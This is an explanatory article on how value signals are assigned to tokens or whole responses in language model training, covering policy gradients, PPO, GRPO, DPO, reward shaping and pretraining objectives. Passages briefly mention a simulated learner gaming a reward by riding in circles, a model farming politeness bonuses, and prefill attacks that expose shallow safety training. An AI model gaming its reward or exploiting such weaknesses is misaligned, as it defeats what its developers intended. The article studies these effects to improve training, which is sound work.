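# Token-level versus sequence-level value signals in language model training

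## What does it mean to attach a value signal to a token?

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes the probability of each possible next token. A token can be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. To generate text, a program samples one token from these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Developers who want the model to write polite, truthful or safe text train it with a value signal, which is any label, score, weight or comment that marks a piece of text as more or less desirable. The signal can apply to a whole reply, a sentence, a phrase or a single token, and the size of the marked unit is called the signal's grain.

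Token-level value signals show where in a sequence the fault lies, so they seem like an obvious improvement over sequence-level signals. But a single token is odd to judge as good or bad, and readers need some background to understand what a signal attached to one would do.

### How a model learns from text and from scores

Since the model produces text one token at a time, the probability of a whole text is a product: the probability of its first token, times that of the second given the first, and so on. If "train" has probability 0.1 after "The", and "leaves" has probability 0.2 after "The train", the two together have probability 0.02. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

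log π(y) = Σₜ log π(yₜ | earlier text)

Here y is the text, yₜ is its token at position t, and π is the policy, the reinforcement-learning name for the model being trained. The sum is the log-likelihood of the text. Training adjusts the model's parameters to raise this sum, which is the same as lowering the loss, since the loss is the sum with a minus sign. Each token contributes its own term, and in that sense all language model training works on tokens, even when no one has judged them individually.

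Pretraining applies this rule to trillions of tokens, many of them from web text. Midtraining, the last stretch of pretraining, applies it to more carefully selected data, and supervised fine-tuning applies it to prompts paired with answers that somebody considers good. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) points out that these stages share one maximum-likelihood rule and differ mainly in what data the model sees and when. The choice of data still makes a large difference. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives a pretrained model the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model supplies the right name, then continues with text about senators, gambling law and plant patents. A model from the same family with further training answers in two sentences and stops.

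Imitation requires a good example, and people often find it easier to recognise a better answer than to write one. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, therefore showed people four continuations of a passage and asked which was best. They used these choices to train a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and a continuation and outputs one number r. The training modelled the probability of a person choosing continuation b as e^r(b) divided by the sum of e^r over all four. They had found that people struggled to give consistent absolute scores. Comparisons were noisy too: on some of the tasks the researchers agreed with one another only about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. Even so, training with 5,000 comparisons produced a model whose continuations people preferred to the original model's 86% of the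 time. In these style tasks each continuation was 24 tokens long, and people judged it as a whole without marking individual tokens.

A score does not by itself show how to change the parameters. The policy gradient supplies the missing step, and Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, give a short derivation. The aim is to raise the expected reward, Σ π(y) R(y), summed over all possible replies y. Its gradient (the direction in parameter space in which it rises fastest) is Σ R(y) ∇π(y). Calculus gives ∇π(y) = π(y) ∇log π(y), so the gradient becomes

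Σ π(y) R(y) ∇log π(y)

which is just an average over replies that the model itself writes. The recipe, known as REINFORCE, is then to sample a reply, score it, and multiply the gradient of its log-likelihood by the score. Davis and Recht conclude that most reinforcement learning on language models looks like supervised learning on the model's own outputs, with one weight per response. They add a condition: if the model never produces a good answer, there is nothing to reinforce.

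Optimising a language model for a learned reward alone tends to ruin its text. To limit this, Ziegler and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the reward, β log(π(y)/ρ(y)), where π is the model being trained and ρ is the reference model, a frozen copy from before this training. Averaged over texts y sampled from π, the penalty equals β times the KL divergence, which measures how far π's probability distribution has moved from ρ's.

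### A weight for every token

The log-likelihood of a reply is a sum over tokens, so the score that multiplies it also multiplies every term. Nothing in the mathematics requires the multiplier to be the same each time. The general update is

Σₜ wₜ ∇log π(yₜ | earlier text)

with a separate weight wₜ at each position. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, wrote supervised fine-tuning and several reinforcement learning methods in this form and named the weight the gradient coefficient. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, brought pretraining under the same formula.

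In pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, the weight wₜ is 1 for every token. Rejection sampling fine-tuning, which keeps only the model's correct answers, sets wₜ to 1 for all tokens in correct answers and 0 for all tokens in wrong ones. *DeepSeekMath* introduced GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of answers to one question, subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, divides by the standard deviation, and uses the result as wₜ for every token in that answer. Loss masking sets wₜ to 0 for selected tokens, which the model still reads but does not learn to produce. Other methods leave the weights at 1 and change the earlier text instead. Conditional training, for example, adds a quality label there.

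How much a token changes the model depends on both its weight and the probability the model already gave it. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) gives the gradient of the ordinary loss at the network's output scores as the predicted distribution minus a one-hot vector for the actual token. With a weight of 1, a token the model gave a probability of 0.99 gets a push of 0.01, and one it gave 0.02 gets a push of 0.98. With equal weights, the model therefore learns mostly from tokens it gave low probability. A weight of −1 reverses the signs, so the token's score falls and the scores of all other tokens rise, each in proportion to the probability it already had. A penalty doesn't specify a replacement, so it mostly raises the scores of alternatives the model already gave higher probability.

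### "The train leaves at nine, you idiot"

Suppose someone asks when the train leaves, and the model replies with the correct time in eight tokens, including a comma. A developer who dislikes the reply can set the weights in several ways.

| Treatment | The | train | leaves | at | nine | , | you | idiot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate the reply | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Score the reply −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
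| Penalise the insult, ignore the rest | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Penalise the insult, imitate the rest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Mask the insult, imitate the rest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The single score makes "nine" less likely after "The train leaves at", even though "nine" is what the passenger needed. Other sampled replies may give the same time politely and score better, which can offset this effect on average, but the score for this reply alone doesn't show that the time was fine. Labeling only the insult avoids penalizing the time. As the last three rows show, training can still use that label in different ways. It can treat the two marked tokens as text to avoid or merely as text not to learn, and the other six as good text or as no evidence at all.

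The word "you" is harmless in "Thank you" and in "The train leaves at nine, you have an hour". Even in the rude reply, the model has not yet insulted anyone when it produces "you". "Idiot" also has innocent uses, such as in the title of Dostoevsky's novel. A label on a token is therefore a judgement of that token in its context. The formula reflects this because wₜ multiplies the gradient of the probability of yₜ given the earlier text. This only partly protects the harmless uses, because the same parameters produce "you" in every other sentence, and an update in one context also affects similar ones.

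Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, met the same difficulty when they tried to remove medical knowledge from pretraining data. Whether "virus" is a medical or a computer security term depends on its context. They wanted to label the whole phrase "insert the catheter", not only "catheter", so their procedure starts from tokens with a strong medical signal and spreads to neighbours with a weaker one. To label text at scale, they trained a classifier that reads the text on both sides of each token.

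### What "token-level" can refer to

A paper may call a method token-level because a person or program judged individual tokens, or only because the signal enters the loss token by token. Neither usage specifies how much of the text the judge had read.

A model can output a value for every token even if its training labels judge only whole responses. An outcome reward model, for example, estimates the probability that the final answer will be right at every token of a solution. As Lambert explains, its training data contain one label per solution, which the training code copies onto every token. If a solution contains a mistake in its second line but still reaches the right answer, the tokens in that mistake are also labelled "correct".

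GRPO also weights tokens differently within a response, even though the reward is for the response as a whole. Training commonly reuses a batch of responses for several updates, so the policy moves away from the version that generated them. To correct for this, GRPO multiplies each token's weight by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, argue that a ratio based on one sampled token cannot make this correction and adds noise that builds up over long responses. They hold that the unit of optimisation should match the unit of reward, so their algorithm computes one ratio for the whole response. In their experiments with a 30-billion-parameter model, it trained more efficiently than GRPO, even though it excluded a fraction of tokens roughly a hundred times as large from the updates. This counts against using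 per-token ratios with a response-level score, but not against scoring individual tokens. The paper also offers a variant for developers who have a separate advantage for each token.

A fine-grained judgement can also become coarser before it is used in training. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into more interpretable features, to get a reading at every token. It then keeps only the highest value of each feature across a segment of 128 tokens, and gives the result to the model as a description of the coming segment. The signal therefore applies to whole segments, although the readings were taken at each token. The model receives this signal as input, with no change to the weights.

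How much of a reply the judge has read affects the value it gives a token, as well as the accuracy of that value. A person marking the rude reply judges "you" after reading the whole reply, while a value function, which is a network that predicts the final score from the text so far, can't use what comes later. Suppose that insulting replies score −1 and all others 0, that the model follows "nine," with "you" one time in five, and that half of the replies continuing that way turn out insulting. The expected score is −0.1 before "you", −0.5 after it, and −1 after "idiot". A token's advantage is the expected score after it minus the expected score before it, so "you" gets −0.4 and "idiot" gets −0.5. If rudeness is unrelated to the hour, "nine" gets 0.

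The two equal marks in the table record which words make up the insult, whereas these advantages estimate which words changed the expected score, which is credit assignment in the strict sense. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment, treats each token as an action and defines its credit as the expected outcome with that token minus the expected outcome with an alternative in the same place. The result depends on which alternatives are allowed and on how the model would continue afterwards, so changing either changes the credit of "you" even though the reply stays the same. Zhang therefore warns against combining predictive value, semantic plausibility and causal contribution into one unspecified quantity called credit.

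### Three senses of depth

If training has worked and the model answers passengers politely, we can still ask how deep the change goes. "Deep" can mean three things, and each needs a different test.

Depth can mean how far into a response training changes the model's behavior. A model may have learned only to open with "Happy to help", while the rest of its response changes little. Researchers call this shallow alignment. One test is to supply the opening words of the response and see how the model continues. Castillo and colleagues cite attacks that prefill answers this way as a sign of how brittle present safeguards are.

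Depth can also mean whether the behaviour persists under hostile prompts and further training. Castillo and colleagues note earlier evidence that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when the new task is harmless. Another meaning of depth is transfer to unseen cases. A model that has stopped writing "you idiot" may still write "you fool", or sneer without using a rude word.

Rathi and Radford tested both persistence and transfer, though on medical knowledge and refusals, which are only stand-ins for values. For persistence, they fine-tuned their 1.8-billion-parameter models on medical articles until each caught up with a model trained on unfiltered data. A model that had instead undergone unlearning after pretraining needed a third as many tokens to catch up as the loss-masked model, and a thirteenth as many as the model trained with a blank marker in place of medical tokens.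 For transfer, they trained models to refuse health questions while answering ordinary requests, then tried new questions. The model trained with blanked-out tokens refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model. The loss-masked model refused them slightly less often than the unfiltered model, so its greater persistence did not come with better transfer.

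## How much can one score for a whole response teach about its tokens?

A score of −1 for the reply "The train leaves at nine, you idiot" penalises the harmless word "nine" along with the insult. The scores of other replies may offset the penalty on "nine". The mathematics of the policy gradient shows when this happens and how many replies it takes.

### Why irrelevant tokens cancel out

REINFORCE gives every token's gradient the same weight, the reply's score R(y). A developer could instead treat each token as a separate action and weight its gradient by its reward-to-go, the sum of the rewards from that token onwards. Jang (2026), in *AlphaGo Podcast Errata*, points out that the two methods give the same update when the only reward comes at the end, because the reward-to-go is then R(y) at every position.

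At any position, the probabilities of the possible next tokens sum to 1 whatever the parameters are. The average of ∇log π over tokens sampled from the model is therefore zero:

Σₐ π(a) ∇log π(a) = Σₐ ∇π(a) = ∇1 = 0

If the score does not depend on which token the model picks at that position, multiplying by the score leaves the average at zero.

Suppose the model writes the hour as "nine" or "9" equally often, and one reply in ten is insulting whichever form it uses. Insulting replies score −1 and the others 0. An insulting reply pushes the logit of "nine" (the network's raw output for that token, before conversion to a probability) by −0.5 if it contains "nine" and by +0.5 if it contains "9". If 100 replies include ten insulting ones, seven with "nine" and three with "9", the pushes add up to −2, or −0.02 per reply. The pushes cancel on average, but a sample of 100 replies typically leaves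 an imbalance of about 0.016 per reply in one direction or the other. This imbalance shrinks with the square root of the number of replies, so 10,000 replies bring it down to about 0.0016.

On average, training still pushes "you" down. In the earlier example, the model followed "nine," with "you" one time in five, and half of those replies were insulting. The expected push on the logit of "you" is 0.2 × 0.8 × (−0.5) = −0.08, which is its probability, 0.2, times its advantage, −0.4. The same identity holds for every token at every position, so one score per reply moves each token, on average, in proportion to its own advantage, without anyone estimating advantages.

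Using one score for a whole response increases variance. Jang notes that the variance of a sum over T tokens contains T variances and T(T−1)/2 covariances, so in the worst case it grows with the square of the length. A response of 1,000 tokens has 499,500 covariances.

### Baselines, critics and groups

A baseline is a number subtracted from the score before the score multiplies the gradients. By the identity above, a baseline that does not depend on the sampled token does not change the expected update, but it can remove a lot of noise. Scoring polite replies 1 and insulting ones 0 expresses the same preference as before, but now nine replies in ten push all their tokens upwards, and the variance of the push on "nine" rises from 0.025 to 0.225. Subtracting the average score of 0.9 reduces it to 0.0225.

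Reward-to-go removes another kind of noise. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, prove that leaving the rewards received before a token out of its weight doesn't change the expected gradient. Given the earlier text, those rewards are already fixed when the model picks the token, so they act like a baseline. A single final score comes after every token, so there is nothing to leave out. Hand-marked text may not meet the proof's condition that earlier rewards are already fixed. If a judge reads a complete reply before marking its third word, the mark may depend on the seventh. Leaving that mark out of the seventh word's weight can then bias the update.

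Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm of early reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses a baseline that changes from token to token. Its value function, called the critic, estimates V, the expected final score given the text so far. From its estimates PPO computes an error at each token:

δₜ = rₜ + V(text including yₜ) − V(text before yₜ)

Here rₜ is any reward that arrives at that token, and the formula leaves out discounting, which shrinks later rewards. With an exact critic, δₜ equals the token's advantage on average. PPO's usual weight, generalized advantage estimation, also adds in later errors:

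wₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

The setting λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 1, the intermediate V terms cancel, so a token's weight is the final score minus V before that token. GRPO has no critic and gives every token in a reply the same standardised score. The table shows the resulting weights for the rude reply. The PPO weights assume an exact critic, and the GRPO weights assume a group of ten replies in which only this one is insulting.

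| Method | nine | , | you | idiot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| REINFORCE with baseline −0.1 | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| PPO, λ = 1 | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.5 |
| PPO, λ = 0.95 | −0.79 | −0.83 | −0.88 | −0.5 |
| PPO, λ = 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.5 |
| GRPO | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 |

When λ is close to 1, "nine" keeps most of the blame even with a perfect critic, and other replies have to correct this. Setting λ to 0 assigns the blame correctly, but only if the critic is right. Shen and colleagues explain that a real critic is a learned approximation, and at λ = 0 its errors directly bias the weight updates. Raising λ reduces that bias but increases variance.

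GRPO's −3 comes from dividing by the standard deviation. *Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the general values for right-or-wrong scores. If k of G replies succeed, each success gets √((G−k)/k) and each failure gets −√(k/(G−k)). The nine polite replies therefore get +1/3 each. Replies with a rare outcome get large weights, which apply to every token in them.

Both algorithms then multiply the weight by the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one. They also clip, which means that a token stops contributing to the gradient once its ratio has moved past a set limit in the rewarded direction. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, shows that the upper limit restricts rare tokens more than common ones. With the usual limit of 20%, a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before it stops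 contributing, while a token at 0.9 has a limit of 1.08, which no probability can reach. The DAPO team raised the upper limit to 28% to give rare tokens more room. Two tokens with the same advantage can therefore have different effective weights, for reasons unrelated to how much either contributed to the score.

### DPO and the advantages hidden in a policy

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of replies, one of which a person preferred, and needs neither a critic nor a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the usual objective, expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model ρ. The policy π* that maximises it has a known form:

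π*(y) = ρ(y) e^(R(y)/β) / Z

Z depends only on the prompt and makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives R(y) = β log(π*(y)/ρ(y)) + β log Z. In a comparison of two replies to one prompt, the Z terms cancel. Training can therefore fit the policy to the preferences directly, by minimising

−log σ( β log(π(y⁺)/ρ(y⁺)) − β log(π(y⁻)/ρ(y⁻)) )

where y⁺ is the preferred reply, y⁻ is the other one, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability.

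As Wang and colleagues show, every token of the preferred reply gets the same positive weight in the gradient, and every token of the other reply gets the negative of that weight. The weight is largest for pairs that the model ranks wrongly. With β at 0.1, the weights start at +0.05 and −0.05. If the preferred reply is "The train leaves at nine." and the other is "The train leaves at nine, you idiot", the first five tokens have identical contexts, so their gradients cancel exactly and only the tokens after "nine" contribute to the update. When two replies differ from the first word, the gradients don't cancel exactly, and separating relevant from irrelevant tokens again depends on averaging over many pairs.

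Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, worked out what this sorting converges to. They treated each token as an action, with the whole text so far as the situation in which the model takes it. At the optimum, they showed,

β log(π*(yₜ)/ρ(yₜ)) = r(yₜ) + V*(text including yₜ) − V*(text before yₜ)

with both probabilities conditional on the earlier text. V* is the value of a text under the best policy, including the KL penalties still to come. The right-hand side is the token's advantage under that policy. Summed over a reply, the V* terms cancel in pairs and leave the total reward minus V* of the prompt, which is the same for both replies in a comparison. Preferences between whole replies can therefore pin down a policy, and the policy's log ratios contain an advantage for every token.

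This claim is about the optimum, and Rafailov and colleagues note in the same paper that the training data determine how close a real model comes to it. They offer little evidence on credit assignment. They trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. In one post, a job applicant had asked for a salary of 38,000 to 45,000 and received an offer of 38,000. They took a correct summary, changed the offer to 250,000 and the job to a management position, and computed β log(π/ρ) for every token. The values of the altered tokens stood out, while those of the others barely changed. They describe this result as qualitative. An invented salary that contradicts the post is also easier to locate than a misleading emphasis spread over a paragraph.

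A second experiment used the token values for search. If a DPO model's probabilities encode rewards, searching for more probable summaries should find better ones. The researchers had the model keep its five most probable partial summaries at each step instead of one. On 256 test prompts, with GPT-4 as judge, this raised the win rate against the human-preferred summaries by 10 to 15%. Keeping more than five made the summaries much longer and lowered the win rate, as expected when searching against an imperfect reward.

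Averaged over text from the reference model, β log(π/ρ) equals −β times a KL divergence, so it is negative whenever the policy differs from the reference model. A negative value therefore does not by itself mark a bad token. Rafailov and colleagues use the same equation to explain why DPO often lowers the probability of the preferred replies. They attribute this to the usual practice of first fine-tuning the reference model on those replies.

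### Moving reward around inside a response

The V* terms in that equation belong to a family of rewards that Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, had studied long before language models. They asked what extra rewards a developer can add to guide a learner without changing which behaviour is best. Their answer was a difference of potentials. Choose any function Φ of the situation and add, at each step,

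Φ(situation after the step) − Φ(situation before it)

If Φ is set to 0 at the end of the text, the extra rewards over a whole reply sum to −Φ(prompt). This shifts the total reward of every reply to that prompt by the same amount, so the differences between their totals don't change.

Rewards that lack this form can teach the wrong behaviour. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on the theorem, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describe an experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The cyclist learned to ride in circles. With a potential, the penalty for riding away would have equalled the reward for riding back. Similarly, if a language model gets a bonus of 0.2 for each polite phrase, it can collect the bonus repeatedly by adding more of them. Defining Φ as 0.2 times the number of polite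 phrases so far gives the same bonuses along the way but subtracts their total at the end.

The principle is simpler for text. A policy's expected reward depends only on the total for each reply, and so does the formula for π* above. Any redistribution that preserves every total therefore leaves the optimal policy unchanged. It also cannot add a value the score lacked. If raters give full marks to a fluent answer that contains a subtle falsehood, splitting those marks among its tokens creates no penalty for the falsehood. Dense rewards learned from other labels can teach something new because they change the totals, but this means they may also change the optimal policy.

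Redistribution can still make learning faster. Klassen notes that the ideal potential is V* itself, since each step's reward then immediately reflects how good the step was. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a learner with potential-based rewards makes the same updates as one without them that starts from different estimates of how good each action is. The result concerns algorithms that store such estimates, but it illustrates how shaping can give a learner a head start without changing its goal.

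Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that a developer can use the advantages of any policy, even a poor one, as step rewards without changing which behaviour is best. Advantages contain differences of values, so the intermediate values cancel when the advantages are summed. Using the expected final score after each step as that step's reward can fail, because it counts the same future success again at every step. They construct a case in which this loses at least a third of the maximum reward. For example, a solution that keeps a 0.9 chance of success for 20 steps would receive a total reward of 18, while one that is certain to be right and finishes in three steps would receive 3.

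The guarantee does not cover multiplying advantages by unequal token weights. Suppose the replies in a group average 0.5, but those that reach a certain point average 0.9 whether they continue with "nine" or "9", which are equally likely. Both tokens then carry an average advantage of +0.4, and with equal weights their pushes cancel. If a developer doubles the weight of "nine", its logit gets an expected push of +0.1, and the model drifts towards writing "nine" even though the score does not favor it. The bias disappears if the weight depends only on the earlier text, because both tokens then share it, or if the advantage is exact for each token, because both advantages are then zero. Even in these cases, the weights determine which positions have more influence when different positions push the shared parameters in opposite directions.

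### Do step scores require less data?

Averaging needs many replies, so it seems obvious that step-by-step scores should get by with fewer. Jia and colleagues tested this intuition mathematically. In their terms, outcome supervision reveals only the total reward of each attempt, and process supervision reveals the reward of every step. They fit a step-reward function r̂ to the totals by least squares, choosing r̂ so that its sum over each attempt comes close to the observed total. Their theorem says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, for any policy π,

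|J_r̂(π) − J(π)| ≲ H^(3/2) √( C log(|𝓡|/δ) / n )

J is the policy's true expected reward, and J_r̂ is its expected reward according to r̂. H is the number of steps, n is the number of attempts in the data, and 𝓡 is the set of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one. The sign ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor."

C, which expresses the coverage assumption, is the largest ratio, over all situations and actions, between how often π takes an action in a situation and how often the data-collecting policy did. Earlier analyses used the same ratio for complete attempts, which can be exponentially larger. The known guarantees for process supervision also depend on C, so Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome supervision is statistically no harder than process supervision, apart from powers of H.

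The result is surprising because errors on individual steps can cancel in a total. If r̂ is 0.5 too high on one step and 0.5 too low on another, the sum is still correct. The proof relies on different attempts passing through the same situation. When many paths lead into a situation and many lead out of it, an error on the way in can be followed by any of the errors on the way out, not just one that cancels it. For all the totals to fit, the errors must therefore be nearly constant across the paths on each side.

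In ordinary text generation, the situation is the entire text so far, so two replies share no situation after the first token where they differ. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that coverage of situations then reduces to coverage of whole responses. If a new policy makes each of 100 tokens twice as likely as the old one did, C is at least 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. The same C applies to process supervision, so the comparison still holds, but the bound no longer guarantees that a realistic dataset is enough. The powers of H also matter, since offsetting H^(3/2) for 100 steps takes a million times as much data. The theorem is most informative for tasks whose situations can be summarised, for example by a robot's position. It also covers only data collected in advance, whereas PPO and GRPO keep sampling new replies.

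### Averaging over responses or over tokens

Once each token has an advantage, the training code has to combine token losses from responses of different lengths. Standard GRPO averages the tokens within each response and then averages the responses, which divides each token's weight by the length of its response. *DAPO* averages over all tokens in the group at once. Dr. GRPO, a correction to GRPO, divides by a constant based on the maximum length, as *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) describes.

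Take a group of two correct answers, of 10 and 100 tokens, and two wrong ones of 55 tokens each. With scores of 1 and −1, the advantages are also 1 and −1. For Dr. GRPO, let the constant be 1/800, from four answers with a limit of 200 tokens. Before any ratio or clipping comes into play, the correct answers get these weights:

| Rule | Each token of the short answer | Each token of the long answer | Whole short answer | Whole long answer |
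|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.025 | 0.0025 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| DAPO | 0.0045 | 0.0045 | 0.045 | 0.45 |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.00125 | 0.00125 | 0.0125 | 0.125 |

Under GRPO, a token in the short answer counts ten times as much as one in the long answer. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that this makes correct answers shorter, because short ones get a stronger push per token, and wrong answers longer, because long ones get a weaker penalty per token. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports this pattern in a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with per-response averaging, whose wrong answers became longer than its correct ones. In *Falcon Perception-HD*, a model lists the objects in crowded images, so a longer output means more objects found. Early in training, short outputs were more often successful, and per-response averaging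 then pushed the model to list fewer objects, even though the reward was not designed to encourage this.

The DAPO team gave related reasons for counting tokens equally. Averaging per response made the model learn less from long, good solutions and failed to suppress gibberish and repetition in long, bad ones. On AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, the team's changes together raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score from 30% with plain GRPO to 50%. Averaging over tokens contributed only the rise from 41% to 42%, though the team also credits it with making training steadier.

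Huang and colleagues show that token averaging is also biased. With right-or-wrong scores, the rewards and penalties in a group have equal total weight if right and wrong answers are equally long on average. If the wrong answers are three times as long, the penalties get three times the total weight. Huang and colleagues propose averaging over tokens separately within the right and the wrong answers, then weighting each average by its number of answers. They compared this rule with token averaging and per-response averaging on two models and two sets of training problems. Their rule had the highest peak accuracy over six benchmarks in two of the four settings, and each of the others did in one, with at most 1.4 percentage points between best and worst. At the end of training, their rule had the highest accuracy in three of the four. The choice of rule affects length and stability more reliably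 than accuracy.

GSPO, the algorithm of Zheng and colleagues, changes the ratio of new to old probabilities. *HISPO* (2026) writes its ratio for a response of T tokens as the geometric mean of the token ratios:

s = (ratio₁ × ratio₂ × … × ratio_T)^(1/T)

If one token in a 100-token answer has doubled in probability and the others have not changed, GSPO's ratio s is 2^(1/100), or about 1.007, and all 100 tokens get that factor. Under GRPO, the doubled token would have a ratio of 2 and the others 1. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* points out that GSPO keeps GRPO's length bias because it still divides by the length of the response.

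The ratio measures how far the policy has moved on a token, not whether the token helped, so *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) gives it too much significance in objecting that a shared ratio obscures the credit due to single tokens. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) also casts doubt on the ratio. In a preliminary test on a 30-billion-parameter model, GSPO-style training learned at nearly the same pace with or without the ratio as a weight, as long as clipping by response stayed in place. The benefit may therefore come from dropping whole responses that have drifted too far.

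### Practice in 2026

Papers published in 2026 still differ in how they average. Huang and colleagues report that token averaging is the default in verl, a widely used training framework, and *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) uses DAPO as its standard algorithm. *ACLArena* (2026) trains agents in successive stages and uses GSPO throughout, on the grounds that per-token ratios become unstable over long tasks. *HISPO* takes an intermediate approach, dividing a response into segments according to how uncertain the model was at each point.

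These algorithms all start from one score per response and give each of its tokens the same advantage. Jang says AI labs normally do this because they lack good token scores. An answer's helpfulness, or a program's success on its tests, usually depends on the finished text, and the token rewards that people have tried are often misspecified. Jang argues that if developers had reliable token rewards for the tasks they care about, weighting each token by its reward-to-go would greatly reduce the variance.

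## How do control tokens, reward weighting and unlikelihood work in pretraining?

In reinforcement learning, mistaken penalties on harmless tokens average out because the model keeps writing new replies. This does not happen in pretraining, where the text was written by other people and a low score for a web page does not produce a better version of it. If a classifier finds an insult on the page, the developer has to decide what the model should learn from the insult and from the sentences around it.

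In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) compared five alternatives with ordinary pretraining, and later work on value signals in pretraining starts from that comparison. They objected that deleting undesirable text shrinks the supply of data and may leave the model less robust. They wanted to train the model on such text without teaching it to imitate it.

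### Control codes, returns and reward tokens

One of the five methods, conditional training, puts labels into the text, as *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) did earlier. *CTRL* trained a 1.63-billion-parameter model on sequences of 256 or 512 tokens, each beginning with a control code for its source, such as Wikipedia, Horror or Reviews. The model learns which words are likely to follow each code, so a user can choose a code to influence the output. Most codes only named a kind of text, but product reviews also carried a rating. After "Rating: 5.0" the model generated a review praising a hair product, and after "Rating: 1.0" it generated one calling a purchase a complete waste of money. The rating resembles a value signal, but it records the reviewer's opinion of the product rather than the quality of the review.

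In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) used rewards as labels for recordings of games and simulated robots. Before each action, their model takes as input the return-to-go, which is the sum of the rewards still to come in the recording. At test time, the user enters a high return and the model produces actions that fit it. To test whether this amounts to imitating the best part of the data, they also trained ordinary imitators on only the top 10, 25 or 40% of it. On most of the robot tasks, the labelled model did about as well as the best of these imitators. A developer has to try each selection to find the best one, but trains the labelled model only once, on all the data.

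*Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) used reward labels to fine-tune GPT-2. The model writes continuations, a classifier scores each one as a whole, and the program sorts them into five equal groups. Each group has its own reward token, which precedes the text in training. The model then writes new continuations after the token for the best group, and the cycle repeats. A KL penalty keeps the model close to the original. The chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic fell from 52% to 3.5%, compared with 4.4% for PPO. The same classifier supplied the reward and produced these figures. When human judges compared Quark with PPO on the same kind of prompts, they rated each method's text less toxic in 12% of cases.

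### Five objectives for a scored document

Korbak and colleagues moved such labels to pretraining and attached them to segments, which are sentences in prose and lines in code. Let R(s) be the reward of segment s. Ordinary pretraining ignores R and maximises

Σᵢ log π(sᵢ | earlier text)

where each term is itself a sum over the tokens in the segment.

For example, a document might have two sentences, "The train leaves at nine." and "You idiot, ask a clerk." A classifier might give them toxicity probabilities of 0.02 and 0.80. If the reward is minus this probability, the rewards are −0.02 and −0.80. The threshold t between good and bad is −0.1 in this example.

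Filtering keeps or removes whole documents. It keeps the usual objective if the average of R over a document's segments is above t, and sets it to zero otherwise. The average here is −0.41, so filtering removes the timetable along with the insult. In a document of 20 sentences, with the insult at −0.80 and the others at −0.02, the average is −0.059, so the document is kept and the model learns the insult at full weight.

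Conditional training maximises

log π(c₁, s₁, c₂, s₂, …)

where cᵢ is a control token for "good" if R(sᵢ) ≥ t and one for "bad" otherwise. Both sentences keep a weight of 1 on every token, but the model learns them in different contexts. To generate text, a program supplies the "good" token first. Because the control tokens are part of the sum, the model also learns to predict them, and it could write "bad" by itself and carry on accordingly. Korbak and colleagues therefore set the probability of that token to zero during generation.

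Unlikelihood training treats good segments as usual and pushes down every token of a bad one:

Σ_good log π(s | earlier text) + α Σ_bad Σⱼ log(1 − π(yⱼ | earlier text))

The setting α controls the strength of the second part. If a bad token has probability p and α is 1, unlikelihood pushes its logit by −p, whereas a weight of −1 on the ordinary log-likelihood would push it by −(1 − p). An insult with a probability of 0.01 gets a push of −0.01 instead of −0.99, so the penalty shrinks as a token becomes rarer. But the harmless words in a bad sentence are often the most predictable, so they get the largest pushes. If "idiot" has a probability of 0.01 after "You", and "a" has a probability of 0.4 after "ask", "a" is pushed down forty times as hard as "idiot". Training on good sentences then has to raise the probability of "a" again.

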